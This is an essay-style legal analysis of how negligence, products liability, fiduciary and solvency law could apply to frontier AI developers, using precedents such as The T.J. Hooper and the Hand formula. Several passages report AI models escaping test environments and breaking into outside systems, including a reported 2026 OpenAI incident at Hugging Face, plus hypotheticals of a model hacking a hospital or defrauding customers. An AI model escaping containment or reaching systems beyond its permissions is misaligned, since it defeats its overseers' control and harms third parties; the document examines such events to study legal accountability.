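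In the misuse case, victims could argue that the developer had created a "source of danger". *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the Taskforce considers this "not impossible" but expects it to be rare, comparing developers with knife manufacturers, who know that some buyers will commit violent crimes. The firm doubts the comparison because misuse of a model could do far more serious and widespread harm. But it also notes that English judges are very reluctant to impose a duty towards an indeterminate class of people. The people a pandemic might infect are a clear example of such a class.

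Existing law therefore applies in the sense that victims can sue today, but it is much less certain that they would win, particularly in England. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), commenting on the Taskforce's draft, warned that significant questions would remain until English courts had decided actual cases.

### Precedent gives them content

Judges compare new technologies with older ones. The judge in Garcia drew on an earlier Florida decision about the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. That decision treated the app as a product, which suggested that a chatbot app could be one too.

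English law offers a useful comparison for a developer that hands a dangerous model to someone it expects to misuse it. In *Begum v. Maran* (2021), a shipbroker sold a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably go to a Bangladeshi yard with dangerous working practices. The Court of Appeal held that the broker arguably owed a duty of care because it created a source of danger.

Precedents can also help victims prove causation. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), workers had inhaled asbestos while working for several employers, and scientists could not establish whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords allowed them to recover damages from employers who had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggests that courts might take a similar approach if a model's opacity makes ordinary proof impossible. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes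 another principle that may help. English judges view a claimant's evidence more generously if the defendant's breach has made something hard to prove. A company that should have recorded what went into its system but didn't would not benefit from the missing records.

One objection is that precedents can support either side. A developer will compare itself with a knife manufacturer, and its victims will compare it with the shipbroker. American courts have likewise split over whether social media platforms are products. The more serious difficulty is that these cases deal with whether a duty exists, what counts as a product and how to prove causation. They don't establish how long a developer should test a model or how well it must protect the model from theft.

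The usual reply is that courts fill in such details case by case, as they did for cars and factories. That requires many accidents, and cases that end in judgments rather than settlements. Until enough cases have been decided, the Taskforce expects courts to measure care against industry guidance and expert evidence.

### They adjust as practice improves

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that whether a flexible standard is better than a fixed rule depends on cost. Rules cost more to write because lawmakers have to work out in advance what the law requires, while standards cost more to use because everyone has to predict what a court will want, and the court then has to work it out.

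The choice therefore depends heavily on how often people will use the law. In a simplified version of the argument, a rule is cheaper if

R < n × s,

where R is the extra cost of writing the rule, n is the number of times people use it before it goes out of date, and s is how much it saves each time. Suppose a regulator would have to spend $30 million to find out how developers should screen requests about dangerous viruses. If there were no rule, each developer would spend $3 million on its own investigation before each release. The rule pays for itself after ten releases. If a new screening method makes it obsolete after four, the standard is cheaper.

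Kaplow's account supports standards for AI where techniques change within months and each model poses different problems. But it favors rules for conduct that is frequent and uniform, and some precautions against catastrophe are both, even if catastrophes are rare. For example, every frontier developer has to store its weights securely every day, in much the same way.

The Taskforce's statement shows how a standard can adjust by itself. It concludes that professionals could be negligent for failing to use AI if a competent colleague would have used it. For example, a radiologist might be at fault for not using a tool that would have detected a patient's cancer. No court would have expected this ten years ago, and Parliament didn't have to change the law for such a finding to become possible. A fixed number, such as the computing threshold in California's SB 53, stays the same until somebody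 amends it.

But a standard adjusts publicly only when a court applies it, which can't happen until someone has been hurt. Car accidents kill a few people at a time, but an engineered pandemic might kill millions before a court first judges what precautions were reasonable. Until then, developers would have to act on their predictions of that judgment, and an optimistic developer would predict that a court would accept fewer precautions. Judges may also turn a flexible standard into rigid rules, as they did in trust law when they turned a test of prudence into a list of forbidden investments.

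### Judges, boards and insurers know how to use them

American juries decide whether people took reasonable care in thousands of cases about cars, surgery and machinery. Insurers sell policies that cover negligence claims and have experience investigating them. A new liability statute with unfamiliar terms would leave juries and insurers arguing about what those terms meant.

Company directors are also familiar with this kind of standard. Many large American companies, including several AI developers, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The directors had allegedly set up no system to keep themselves informed about food safety. A board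 whose main product might help someone build a weapon would likewise be unwise not to set up a system to keep itself informed about that risk.

The objection is that a court can know the legal test without understanding the AI system. The post on Eric Goldman's blog describes the Garcia judge as "flummoxed" by generative AI. Even the developers may not know why a model behaved as it did, because it acquired its behaviour in training. The Taskforce suggests that courts would then look at the training data and at how the developer tested the model's outputs. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the model's failure hard to predict.

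Courts have ways of dealing with technical evidence. A&O Shearman mentions experiments that compare a system's behaviour with different inputs or safeguards. After an attack on a power grid, for example, an expert could send the attacker's requests to the same model 100 times with the existing filter and 100 times with a better one. If the model produced working code 90 times with the existing filter and three times with the better one, a jury would have good evidence that the better filter would have made a difference. The jury would still have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have installed that filter.

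For insurers, the objection is harder to answer. They know how to investigate a claim of carelessness, but they base their prices on past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes.

### They cover dangers that a narrower law would miss

The duty to take reasonable care is not limited to a list of dangers, whereas a statute that lists particular dangers may leave some out. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, may not cover the attacker in the power-grid example. This breadth is central to Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence against scholars who would replace it with strict, vicarious or products liability. A foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) may be used both as a chatbot and to write software, so a law written for one function will soon fail to cover another.

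Products liability, for example, is an imperfect fit for AI because it deals mainly with defective products that companies distribute commercially, while a model can do enormous harm without anyone having bought it.

| How the harm happens | Why products liability may not apply | What a negligence claim would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal a model's weights and use them in an attack | The developer did not supply the model to anyone | Did the developer protect the weights carefully enough? |
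| A model causes harm while its developer is using it internally | The developer has not sold or released it | Did the developer test and contain it carefully enough? |
| The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download | There may be no commercial sale | Was publication reasonable, given how people might use the model? |
| The developer gives a dangerous model to an unsuitable customer | The model works as intended, so it has no defect | Did the developer check the customer carefully enough? |

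In July 2026, an OpenAI model being used internally escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A law covering only products on the market would hardly have applied to that attack, even if the damage had been far worse.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence accounts better for benefits to people who don't pay for them. Suppose a model that finds flaws in software prevents $10 billion of cybercrime and enables $3 billion, while its developer earns $1 billion. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $2 billion and might withdraw the model, although society would be $7 billion worse off without it. Under a negligence standard, a court could find the release reasonable if the developer had taken sensible precautions. Victims of the $3 billion in crime would then bear their own losses.

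But negligence has its own gap, since it rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm. If a company's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the developer generally owes no duty in negligence, and the customer can't sue the agent because it isn't a legal person. The same gap could appear on a much larger scale if a model emptied a million bank accounts without damaging any property. Ramakrishnan proposes enlarging the duty of care so that developers must take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Courts could also draw on contract and fiduciary law to fill out the duty. This would cover the bank accounts, but judges would have to change the law, which weakens the claim that existing standards are ready to use.

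One objection is that liability may discourage developers from looking for dangers. A developer that studies whether its model could help design a virus creates documents that a plaintiff can later use to show that it foresaw the harm, while a rival that never investigated would have none. The Taskforce's statement raises a similar problem for companies that build applications on models, because they may be more likely to owe a duty if they have sent out safety updates. A&O Shearman replies that failing to send updates could itself be careless and would make an accident more likely.

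Ramakrishnan, one of the strongest defenders of negligence, concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse. Ramakrishnan argues that government bodies or neutral experts should check, before any accident, whether developers are properly investigating their risks. Negligence would remain as a backstop in case the industry captured its regulator or the regulator lacked the necessary expertise.

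### How the European Union borrowed

Legislators can also update an old standard. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 keeps the 1985 directive's basic rule that manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It expands the definition of a product to cover software, including AI systems that users access over the internet. Member states must apply the new rules to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

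This solves a problem that English courts still have. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which followed the older directive, probably doesn't cover software unless it is part of a physical product such as a robot. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, plans to review that limit.

Under the revised directive, a third party's contribution to the harm also does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a model's safeguards were defective, the developer could not avoid liability merely by showing that a criminal had bypassed them. But only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, and damage to their property or data. A factory that lost $50 million of production in a blackout would receive no compensation under the directive. Free, open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, and the preamble says that information itself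 is not a product. A developer might argue that instructions for making a pathogen are information, a distinction close to the one the Florida court drew in Garcia.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have left each country's negligence law in place but made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove causation. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap because it does not address private-law liability, as SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes.

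The EU therefore has a common liability rule for defective AI products, but each of its 27 member states applies its own negligence rules to AI developers. This is partly because member states had already shared a product liability rule for almost 40 years, so extending it to software was a modest step. They had never had a common negligence rule to extend.

### Fiduciary duty and the problem of strangers

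Company directors, like trustees, are fiduciaries, but they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A court won't second-guess their decision unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption.

These duties can encourage directors to take risks with other people's lives. Suppose a board is deciding whether to release a model that would earn $1 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. If the company can lose only its $50 billion of assets, it expects to gain $0.5 billion, while strangers bear $1.5 billion of expected harm. Directors who studied these figures carefully and released the model might have served their shareholders well.

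Shareholders can sue directors who ignore safety, as in the ice cream case, but the money doesn't normally go to the victims. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders accused the company's directors of failing to oversee safety. The suit settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

Some AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have become public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. Under the Delaware statute, this balancing requirement creates no duty to those people, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

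The best-known attempt to extend fiduciary duty to technology companies is Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Balkin, a law professor, compares online companies with doctors and lawyers. Like patients and clients, the companies' users have to reveal sensitive information, can't easily see what happens to it, and depend on the company not to use it against them. Balkin concludes that these companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. A group of senators proposed such duties in the Data Care Act of 2018, but Congress did not pass it.

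Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors of a company such as Facebook already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who profit when it collects more data and keeps users online longer. A doctor may sometimes be tempted to put money ahead of a patient, but a company that depends on targeted advertising faces that conflict constantly. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty of loyalty would distract legislators from stronger measures, such as limits on the business model or on the companies' market power. Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so they would have to obey a statute that required loyalty to users.

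Balkin's reply works if a legislature passes the statute. But the analogy with doctors depends on a relationship, and most potential victims of an AI catastrophe don't have one with the developer. A developer also couldn't be loyal to all of them, because they include its users, its competitors, people a new drug from the model would save and people a new virus would kill. A trustee can put one family's interests first, but a developer would have to weigh everyone's interests against one another, which reasonable care already requires.

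In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Balkin treats businesses that use algorithms as fiduciaries only for their clients and users. He argues that they owe everyone else a public duty not to push the costs of their activities onto others. He compares breaches of this duty to pollution, which the law addresses through negligence, nuisance and regulation rather than trust.

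The English case *Tulip Trading v. Bitcoin Association* (2023) goes a little further. The Court of Appeal held that developers of cryptocurrency software might owe fiduciary duties to the currency's owners because they controlled the code and actively updated it. A&O Shearman cites the case to support the idea that active maintenance can create a duty. But the owners had placed their property in a system the developers controlled, which strangers to an AI model have not done. A hospital that ran its records on a model might have a better argument that it was owed a duty.

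### Whether solvency rules transfer better

Solvency rules don't depend on loyalty to a particular person. A motor insurer, for example, has to hold money for the pedestrians its customers will injure next year, even though it doesn't know who they are and has never dealt with them. European law gives those pedestrians a direct claim against the insurer after an accident.

Requiring developers to be able to pay for the harm they cause fits AI better than trust law's duty of loyalty, because a supervisor can check a developer's ability to pay before there are any victims.

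Solvency law also covers who is paid first when an insurer fails. In Europe, policyholders rank ahead of most other creditors. In most bankruptcies, by contrast, accident victims rank behind lenders who hold security over the company's property. If a developer had $50 billion of assets and owed $30 billion to lenders with security over its data centres, the victims of a $200 billion disaster would have to share the remaining $20 billion with other creditors. A legislature could give AI victims a priority similar to that of policyholders, though lenders would probably charge developers more as a result.

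Trust law can still be useful for holding compensation money. American bankruptcy courts have set up trusts to pay people with asbestos diseases, including people who won't fall ill for decades, and the law requires a representative for those future claimants. These trustees do owe duties to strangers, because a court has created a fund and named them as its beneficiaries. But it is hard to decide how much money the fund needs. The trust for victims of the Johns-Manville company, which opened in 1988, received so many more claims than expected that by 1995 it was paying only 10% of each claim's value.

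An AI fund would have to estimate its future claims before it had received any, which would be harder than the task asbestos trustees faced, because they could base their estimates on thousands of people who were already sick. Motor insurers also collect a premium for every risk they accept, while a frontier developer collects nothing from the strangers it endangers and would have to fund its reserve from investors or sales. And a solvency rule protects only people who would have a legal claim, so under negligence the fund would pay nothing to the victims of a developer that had taken reasonable care.

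## Reasonable care where no settled practice exists

Courts determine what reasonable care required of a defendant by looking at what others in the industry do, deferring to the standards of a profession, adopting a rule from a safety statute, or weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. For frontier AI, courts have little on which to base a decision under any of these methods.

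### Custom and The T.J. Hooper

Custom, the usual practice of an industry, is good evidence of reasonable care because a precaution that most people take must be affordable and probably works. Custom can be informal. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a farmer kept a haystack near his neighbours' buildings despite their repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the buildings burned. The farmer had departed from common practice and was liable, although no association had published a standard for haystacks.

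But an industry can't set its own legal standard. In March 1928, two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tugs did at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. He accepted that reasonable care is usually common practice, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. Some precautions are so important that a company is at fault for omitting them even if all its competitors omit them too.

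Hand could name the missing device, a radio receiver, and say what it would have done. Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, one tug company had already installed them, and other tugs that heard the forecast had taken shelter. He found no settled custom either way, so he decided that the owners who had bought radios were right and the others too slack.

A court could treat AI developers the same way if it could tell which of them had chosen the right precautions. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they keep many of their safety practices confidential. If two out of five let outsiders test a model for a month before release and the other three don't, the industry hardly has a custom. No disaster has yet shown whether the month of testing makes a difference.

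There is also reason to distrust any custom that emerges soon. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) point out in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that custom carries weight in court largely because it reflects what an industry has learned over many years. A practice that developers adopted only months ago reflects very little such learning and may show only that they copied one another.

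### Professional standards

Courts defer much more to doctors. A surgeon meets the standard of care by doing what members of the profession in good standing ordinarily do, and other doctors testify about what that is. Choi thinks this "customary care" standard may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonableness, because AI practices are changing quickly and vary across uses. Under it, developers could follow different methods without a court having to choose the best one.

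Choi does not think this lets the industry regulate itself. Experts would have to testify about what developers do, which would make those practices more public. Courts could still condemn practices so bad that nobody needs an expert to recognise them. The Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun compiling lists of the worst cybersecurity practices, and Choi would like a similar list for AI.

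Software engineers never agreed on what counts as reasonable development, but Choi sees some reasons to expect more agreement among AI developers. Those building the most capable models all use deep neural networks, choose from a narrow range of designs, and are few in number because the work takes so much skill and money. But they could agree on how to build a capable model without agreeing on how to make it safe. The US government's main guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists broad aims such as safety, fairness and privacy. It leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". Two developers could follow the framework, test similar models and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release them.

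AI engineers also lack the licensing that helps to justify deference to doctors. Doctors can lose their licence for bad practice, so lawsuits aren't the only check on the profession. Hurwitz and Lu compare AI engineers with the sales representatives who advise surgeons during operations on how to use a company's implants. The representatives may know more about the device than anyone else in the room, but they don't belong to a licensed profession, and courts have had trouble deciding which standard applies to them.

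Deference to industry custom is also harder to justify when the victims are strangers. A patient can ask about a doctor's methods and go elsewhere, but people who catch an engineered virus never chose the developer whose model helped create it. Under a purely customary standard, they could not make the argument that succeeded in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry was too lax.

### Breach of a safety statute

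In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit and killed a man who was driving a buggy at night without the lights that a New York statute required. The state's highest court held that driving without the lights was negligence in itself, so a jury could not decide that he had been careful enough. This doctrine, called negligence per se, applies if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred.

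Courts sometimes excuse the breach of a safety statute. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a car hit two people who were walking along a highway on the side that a statute prohibited. They had chosen that side because traffic was much heavier on the other. The court did not treat their breach as negligence, because obeying the statute would have put them in more danger.

The breach must also be connected to the accident. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical licence. The court held that the missing licence did not prove that the treatment was careless. The same problem could arise with California's SB 53, which sets a 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents. If a developer reports an incident on day 20 and a different model later causes a blackout, the late report is little evidence of how carefully the company tested that model. The victims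 would have a better argument if the report concerned the flaw that caused the blackout and a timely report could have alerted grid operators before it happened.

Negligence per se works best with specific rules, such as a requirement to use lights at night. If a statute only told developers to take reasonable care, the court would still have to decide what reasonable care requires. Current state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents. They don't specify how long to test a model or how to isolate it during a test. Federal executive orders are even less useful to victims because, as Hurwitz and Lu note, they often state that they create no rights that private parties can enforce. President Trump revoked the main order on AI safety in January 2025.

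Even a specific rule normally sets only a minimum. A developer that breaks it may automatically be negligent, but one that complies can still be negligent if a reasonable company would have done more. Companies that ask for safety standards hoping for protection from lawsuits will usually get that protection only if a legislature expressly grants it.

### The Hand formula

Hand also devised the best-known test that doesn't depend on custom. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and it sank with its cargo. Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that this depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner was careless if

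B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually take P to mean the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and the possible accident would cause $100 billion of harm. The precaution is due if it reduces the probability by more than

$500 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points.

After an accident, each side would hire an expert to estimate the reduction.

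| Estimate | Reduction in probability | Expected harm prevented | Was the precaution due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's expert | 0.1 percentage points | $100 million | No |
| Victims' expert | 2 percentage points | $2 billion | Yes |

The jury can't safely average the two estimates, because the outcome depends on which average it uses. The arithmetic mean is 1.05 points, which is high enough to require the precaution. The geometric mean, which statisticians often prefer for estimates that differ by a large multiple, is about 0.45 points, which is too low to require it.

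If this dispute were about car brakes, accident data would settle it within a few years, because millions of cars are on the road. But an AI accident with a 2% chance each year would happen on average once in 50 years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

The same uncertainty affects how long a developer must test a model. Suppose each month of testing costs $100 million in delay and halves the remaining chance of a $100 billion accident. If the chance starts at 1%, the first month prevents $500 million of expected harm, the second $250 million and the third $125 million. The fourth would prevent only $62.5 million, so the developer should stop after three.

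| Chance of an accident before testing | Months of testing that are worth their cost |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | None |
| 1% | Three |
| 10% | Six |

If a court could not tell whether the initial chance of catastrophic harm was 0.1% or 10%, it could not determine whether reasonable care required six months of testing or none.

The size of the loss is also open to argument. Suppose a court counted only the harm for which victims could recover damages, and that came to $40 billion of the $100 billion. To justify its cost, the $500 million precaution would then have to reduce the probability of the catastrophe by 1.25 percentage points instead of 0.5.

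Hand put no numbers into the formula, and American judges seldom read it to juries, but lawyers and experts still argue about risks and costs. Because the victims have the burden of proof, the developer wins if the jury finds the opposing experts equally convincing. The judge may also exclude an expert whose estimate does not rest on a reliable method, and it is unclear what a reliable method would be for an accident that has never happened.

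Some victims would lose even after proving that the developer should have taken a precaution. Suppose a $500 million precaution would have reduced the chance of a $100 billion accident from 5% to 4%. The developer was careless to omit it, because it would have prevented $1 billion of expected harm. But four out of five such accidents would have happened even with the precaution, so the victims can't show that the carelessness probably caused theirs unless the court relaxes the ordinary test of causation, as English judges did for asbestos.

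### How courts have used technical standards

Where no settled practice exists, courts might look to formal technical standards. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish detailed specifications for subjects ranging from machinery to management, and several already cover AI. To study how American courts treat such standards, Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions that mentioned terms such as "industry standard" together with liability, negligence or defective design. They read the results and kept 107 cases in which the court had seriously discussed whether a standard mattered.

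Hurwitz and Lu's collection of cases is not a representative sample, and they consider it too small for statistical analysis. It also leaves out disputes that settled before a judge wrote an opinion. They disclose that ChatGPT looked for patterns in their case summaries and wrote the first draft of the survey, which they then revised. A few citations in the published version are garbled, and one combines the names of two cases. The survey is therefore more useful for showing how courts handle standards than for measuring how often they choose each approach.

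Its main finding is that defendants almost never win a case just by complying with a standard and rarely lose one just by departing from it. *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a maritime negligence case against an electricity company, illustrates the difference between a standard and a law. The court treated the national electrical safety code and the company's internal standards as evidence of what reasonable care required. But the company had also broken a condition of its federal permit, which supported a finding of negligence per se.

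Otherwise, a great deal depends on what a party wants the standard to prove.

| Case | What one side wanted to show | What the court decided | A similar dispute about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fillingane v. Siemens* | A 1975 standard proved what the industry knew in 1974 | Publication in 1975 did not prove earlier knowledge | Using a 2027 testing standard to show what developers knew in 2026 |
| *Sappington v. Skyjack* | A later standard proved that a more stable design had been feasible | The jury could hear about it | Using a later filter to show that a developer could have built one sooner |
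| *Whyte v. Stanley Works* | A standard for using hammers proved that the user had misused one | Excluded, because jurors might think the standard bound the user | Using industry advice on safe prompts to blame a user |
| *Sullivan v. Werner* | Compliance with industry standards proved that a product was safe | Excluded, because strict liability concerns the product and not the maker's conduct | Using a safety certificate to defend a strict products liability claim |

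Courts also ask who wrote the standard. One Wisconsin case included evidence that the committee behind a supposed consensus standard did not represent a broad cross-section of interests. Victims could raise the same objection to an AI standard that developers had largely written.

If a company departs from its own safety policies or usual practice and so increases the danger, a court may also treat that as evidence of carelessness. For example, if a frontier developer publishes a protocol promising two rounds of outside tests and then skips the second to meet a launch date, victims can point to a specific standard it failed to meet. Developers may respond to this legal risk by promising less.

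### Why early AI standards will probably be evidence only

Technical standards have usually followed accidents. Nineteenth-century railways ran for decades before their trade associations settled on designs for couplings and brakes, some of which Congress later wrote into law. By then, engineers had a long record of what went wrong. Governments and companies are now trying to write AI standards before they have much of a record. Hurwitz and Lu therefore doubt that courts will soon let these standards define reasonable care or protect the companies that follow them.

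Many of the standards also describe how a company should organise itself. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out a management system for AI, and a company can be certified as identifying risks, documenting its decisions and reviewing them. The certificate doesn't show whether the company's model would help someone attack a power grid, so victims could argue that a developer's safeguards were too weak even if it had followed the standard perfectly.

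Experts can use such standards to explain to a jury how a competent company manages risk, or to show that a precaution was possible. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a crash involving the company's driver-assistance system, Tesla wanted to cite an engineering standard that sorts automated driving into levels. It argued that its system was level 2, which requires constant driver supervision. The judge allowed Tesla to rely on the standard at trial, but in August 2025 the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

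However, a practice adopted to provide evidence in court can become customary. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated medical X-rays in 1895, and many doctors at first saw them as a toy. By 1897, American courts were admitting X-ray images in injury cases. Surgeons were soon advised to take them in difficult cases, partly to protect themselves in court. AI developers may likewise adopt NIST's framework to have something to show a jury. If enough of them do, the framework could become the usual practice before anyone knows whether it prevents accidents.

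Hurwitz and Lu use cases about ladders, forklifts and cars to predict how courts will treat AI, and they acknowledge that judges could behave differently. A jury with no other way to decide what was reasonable might well accept a familiar framework as good enough.

### When several leading developers fail alike

A shared practice may offer little reassurance, as test environments show. Besides the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems during tests in 2026.

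Suppose a model escapes in a similar way next year and disables a hospital network. The developer might defend itself by proving that its test environment was as secure as its competitors'. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, that would not be a complete defence, because common practice may itself be careless. Several failures at leading companies would be good reason to suspect that it was.

But failures at four companies don't prove carelessness at any of them. Perhaps no one yet knew how to contain such capable models. The failures could also have had unrelated causes, such as a wrong setting at one company and an unknown software flaw at another, in which case there may have been no common practice to condemn. The victims would still have to identify a precaution that was available at the time, as the radio was for the tugs. They might argue that the developer should have disconnected the test machines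 from the internet. The developer could reply that it had to test how the model behaved online, and the court would have to decide whether a simulated internet would have been good enough.

The tug owners' victims could also point to a company that had done better. If most of the leading AI developers have failed in the same way, there may be no careful competitor to compare them with. Experts from a neighbouring field, such as researchers who study computer viruses on isolated machines, could describe their own methods instead. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts sometimes let experts rely on an "equivalent" standard where none exists for the product, and leave the jury to decide how much weight to give it.

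The 2026 incidents will probably matter most as a warning. In *Crawford v. ITW Food Equipment Group* (2020), a federal appeals court treated official reports of earlier accidents as relevant to whether a manufacturer should have foreseen another. A developer whose model breaks out of a test in 2027 can't say that nobody expected it, though the first developer this happened to plausibly could.

If a developer makes its test environment more secure after an AI system escapes, victims generally can't use the improvement to prove that the developer was careless. American courts exclude this evidence so that companies aren't afraid to fix things after an accident. But they may admit it if the developer claims the improvement would have been impossible.

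### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Victims would find it easier to prove negligence if they didn't have to identify the missing precaution. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say who had dropped it or why, but the court ruled for him because barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody is careless. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

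Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" for AI, under which a jury could find a developer careless solely because its model behaved in a clearly flawed way. Ramakrishnan reasons that a developer whose model malfunctions so badly has probably either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the problem or released the model despite knowing about it.

Courts could define a malfunction as model behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, that violates society's clear expectations of safety, or that goes against the developer's specific intentions. They could also leave the term undefined at first, as American courts did with "defect" in the early days of products liability.

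A milder version of the doctrine would allow, but not require, the jury to infer carelessness. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. The difference could decide a case like the earlier dispute over a $500 million precaution. If the jury can't choose between 0.1 and 2 percentage points, the developer wins under the ordinary rule and loses under the stronger version.

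The doctrine would not cover every mistake. A medical chatbot that invents plainly false information may be malfunctioning. But if it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, a patient would still need other evidence of carelessness, because good doctors also make such mistakes.

A model that breaks out of a test and hacks a hospital would be a malfunction under any of the definitions. The attack on the power grid is harder to classify because the model did what its user asked. Knowingly helping an attacker is a crime, but a person the attacker has fooled may not be guilty, and this attacker might have posed as a security engineer testing the grid's defences. The model might still have malfunctioned if its developer had intended it to refuse all such requests. Because defining malfunction by the developer's intentions could penalise developers for having strict ones, Ramakrishnan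 would also count behaviour that a developer was negligent not to forbid, which would again require the court to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

For the most novel accidents, the inference itself is open to doubt. People know from experience that careful workers don't drop barrels on passers-by, but no one has comparable experience of how often models escape from careful developers. If the leading companies all have escapes, either they are all careless or escapes can happen despite good care, and another escape doesn't show which. The doctrine is more convincing for Ramakrishnan's main example, a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user to die, because a developer can easily test for that before release.

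Some scholars would object that victims who can win so easily have less reason to investigate the company's conduct. Such investigations can alert regulators and damage the reputations of careless firms. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make people with strong claims bear extra legal costs for the public's benefit. Victims would also still have a reason to investigate, because proof of especially bad conduct can bring punitive damages. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week to release a model before Google's. No malfunction doctrine was available to them, but they would have much the same reason to make this allegation if one were.

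### Whether liability discourages the search for risks

Developers may avoid studying dangers for fear of creating evidence against themselves. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because the public depends so heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets has a model with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion epidemic. A $20 million study would reveal the danger, and a $400 million safeguard would then cut the chance to 0.1%. The study and the safeguard together would prevent $900 million of expected harm for $420 million.

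If the company never does the study, its lawyers expect a 30% chance that a jury would find it careless after an epidemic. If it does the study and ignores the result, they expect a 90% chance. If it installs the safeguard, they expect a jury to find that it took reasonable care.

| What the developer does | Cost of study and safeguard | Expected liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | Nothing | $150 million (1% × 30% × $50 billion) | $150 million |
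| Looks and ignores the result | $20 million | $450 million (1% × 90% × $50 billion) | $470 million |
| Looks and installs the safeguard | $420 million | Nothing | $420 million |

The company saves $270 million by staying ignorant, and the public bears a much larger risk.

Negligence law has a partial answer, since courts judge defendants by what they should have known. The farmer in *Vaughan v. Menlove* was held liable even though he sincerely believed that his hay was safe. If a jury were just as likely to hold a developer liable for failing to do the study as for ignoring its results, the figure in the first row of the table would rise to $450 million, and the company would do better to do the study and install the safeguard. But the jury would have to find that a reasonable developer would have done the study. It might do so for well-known dangers, such as help with familiar pathogens.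 But there is no usual practice of looking for a danger that no one has yet imagined, so a developer that doesn't look for one is fairly safe from liability.

The stronger version of the malfunction doctrine would also help, because a developer that had to prove its own care would need records of its tests. But the developer would still have a reason to keep alarming results from the public and its competitors, and the doctrine doesn't cover harm that involves no malfunction, such as harm from stolen models.

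Developers still look for dangers and publish some of what they find. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In June 2026, it reported that one of them had reached that point. Victims of a biological attack could use both reports to help show that OpenAI had foreseen the danger. Fear of liability has therefore not stopped such research, although no developer has yet had to defend its internal studies in a trial over a catastrophe. Outsiders also cannot tell how many studies the companies' lawyers have discouraged.

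## Setting reserves and premiums without a record of losses

Actuaries usually set a reserve by estimating how often losses will occur and how large they will be. Motor insurers can estimate both from millions of past claims. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so a regulator deciding how much a prudent developer should hold in reserve would have no such record.

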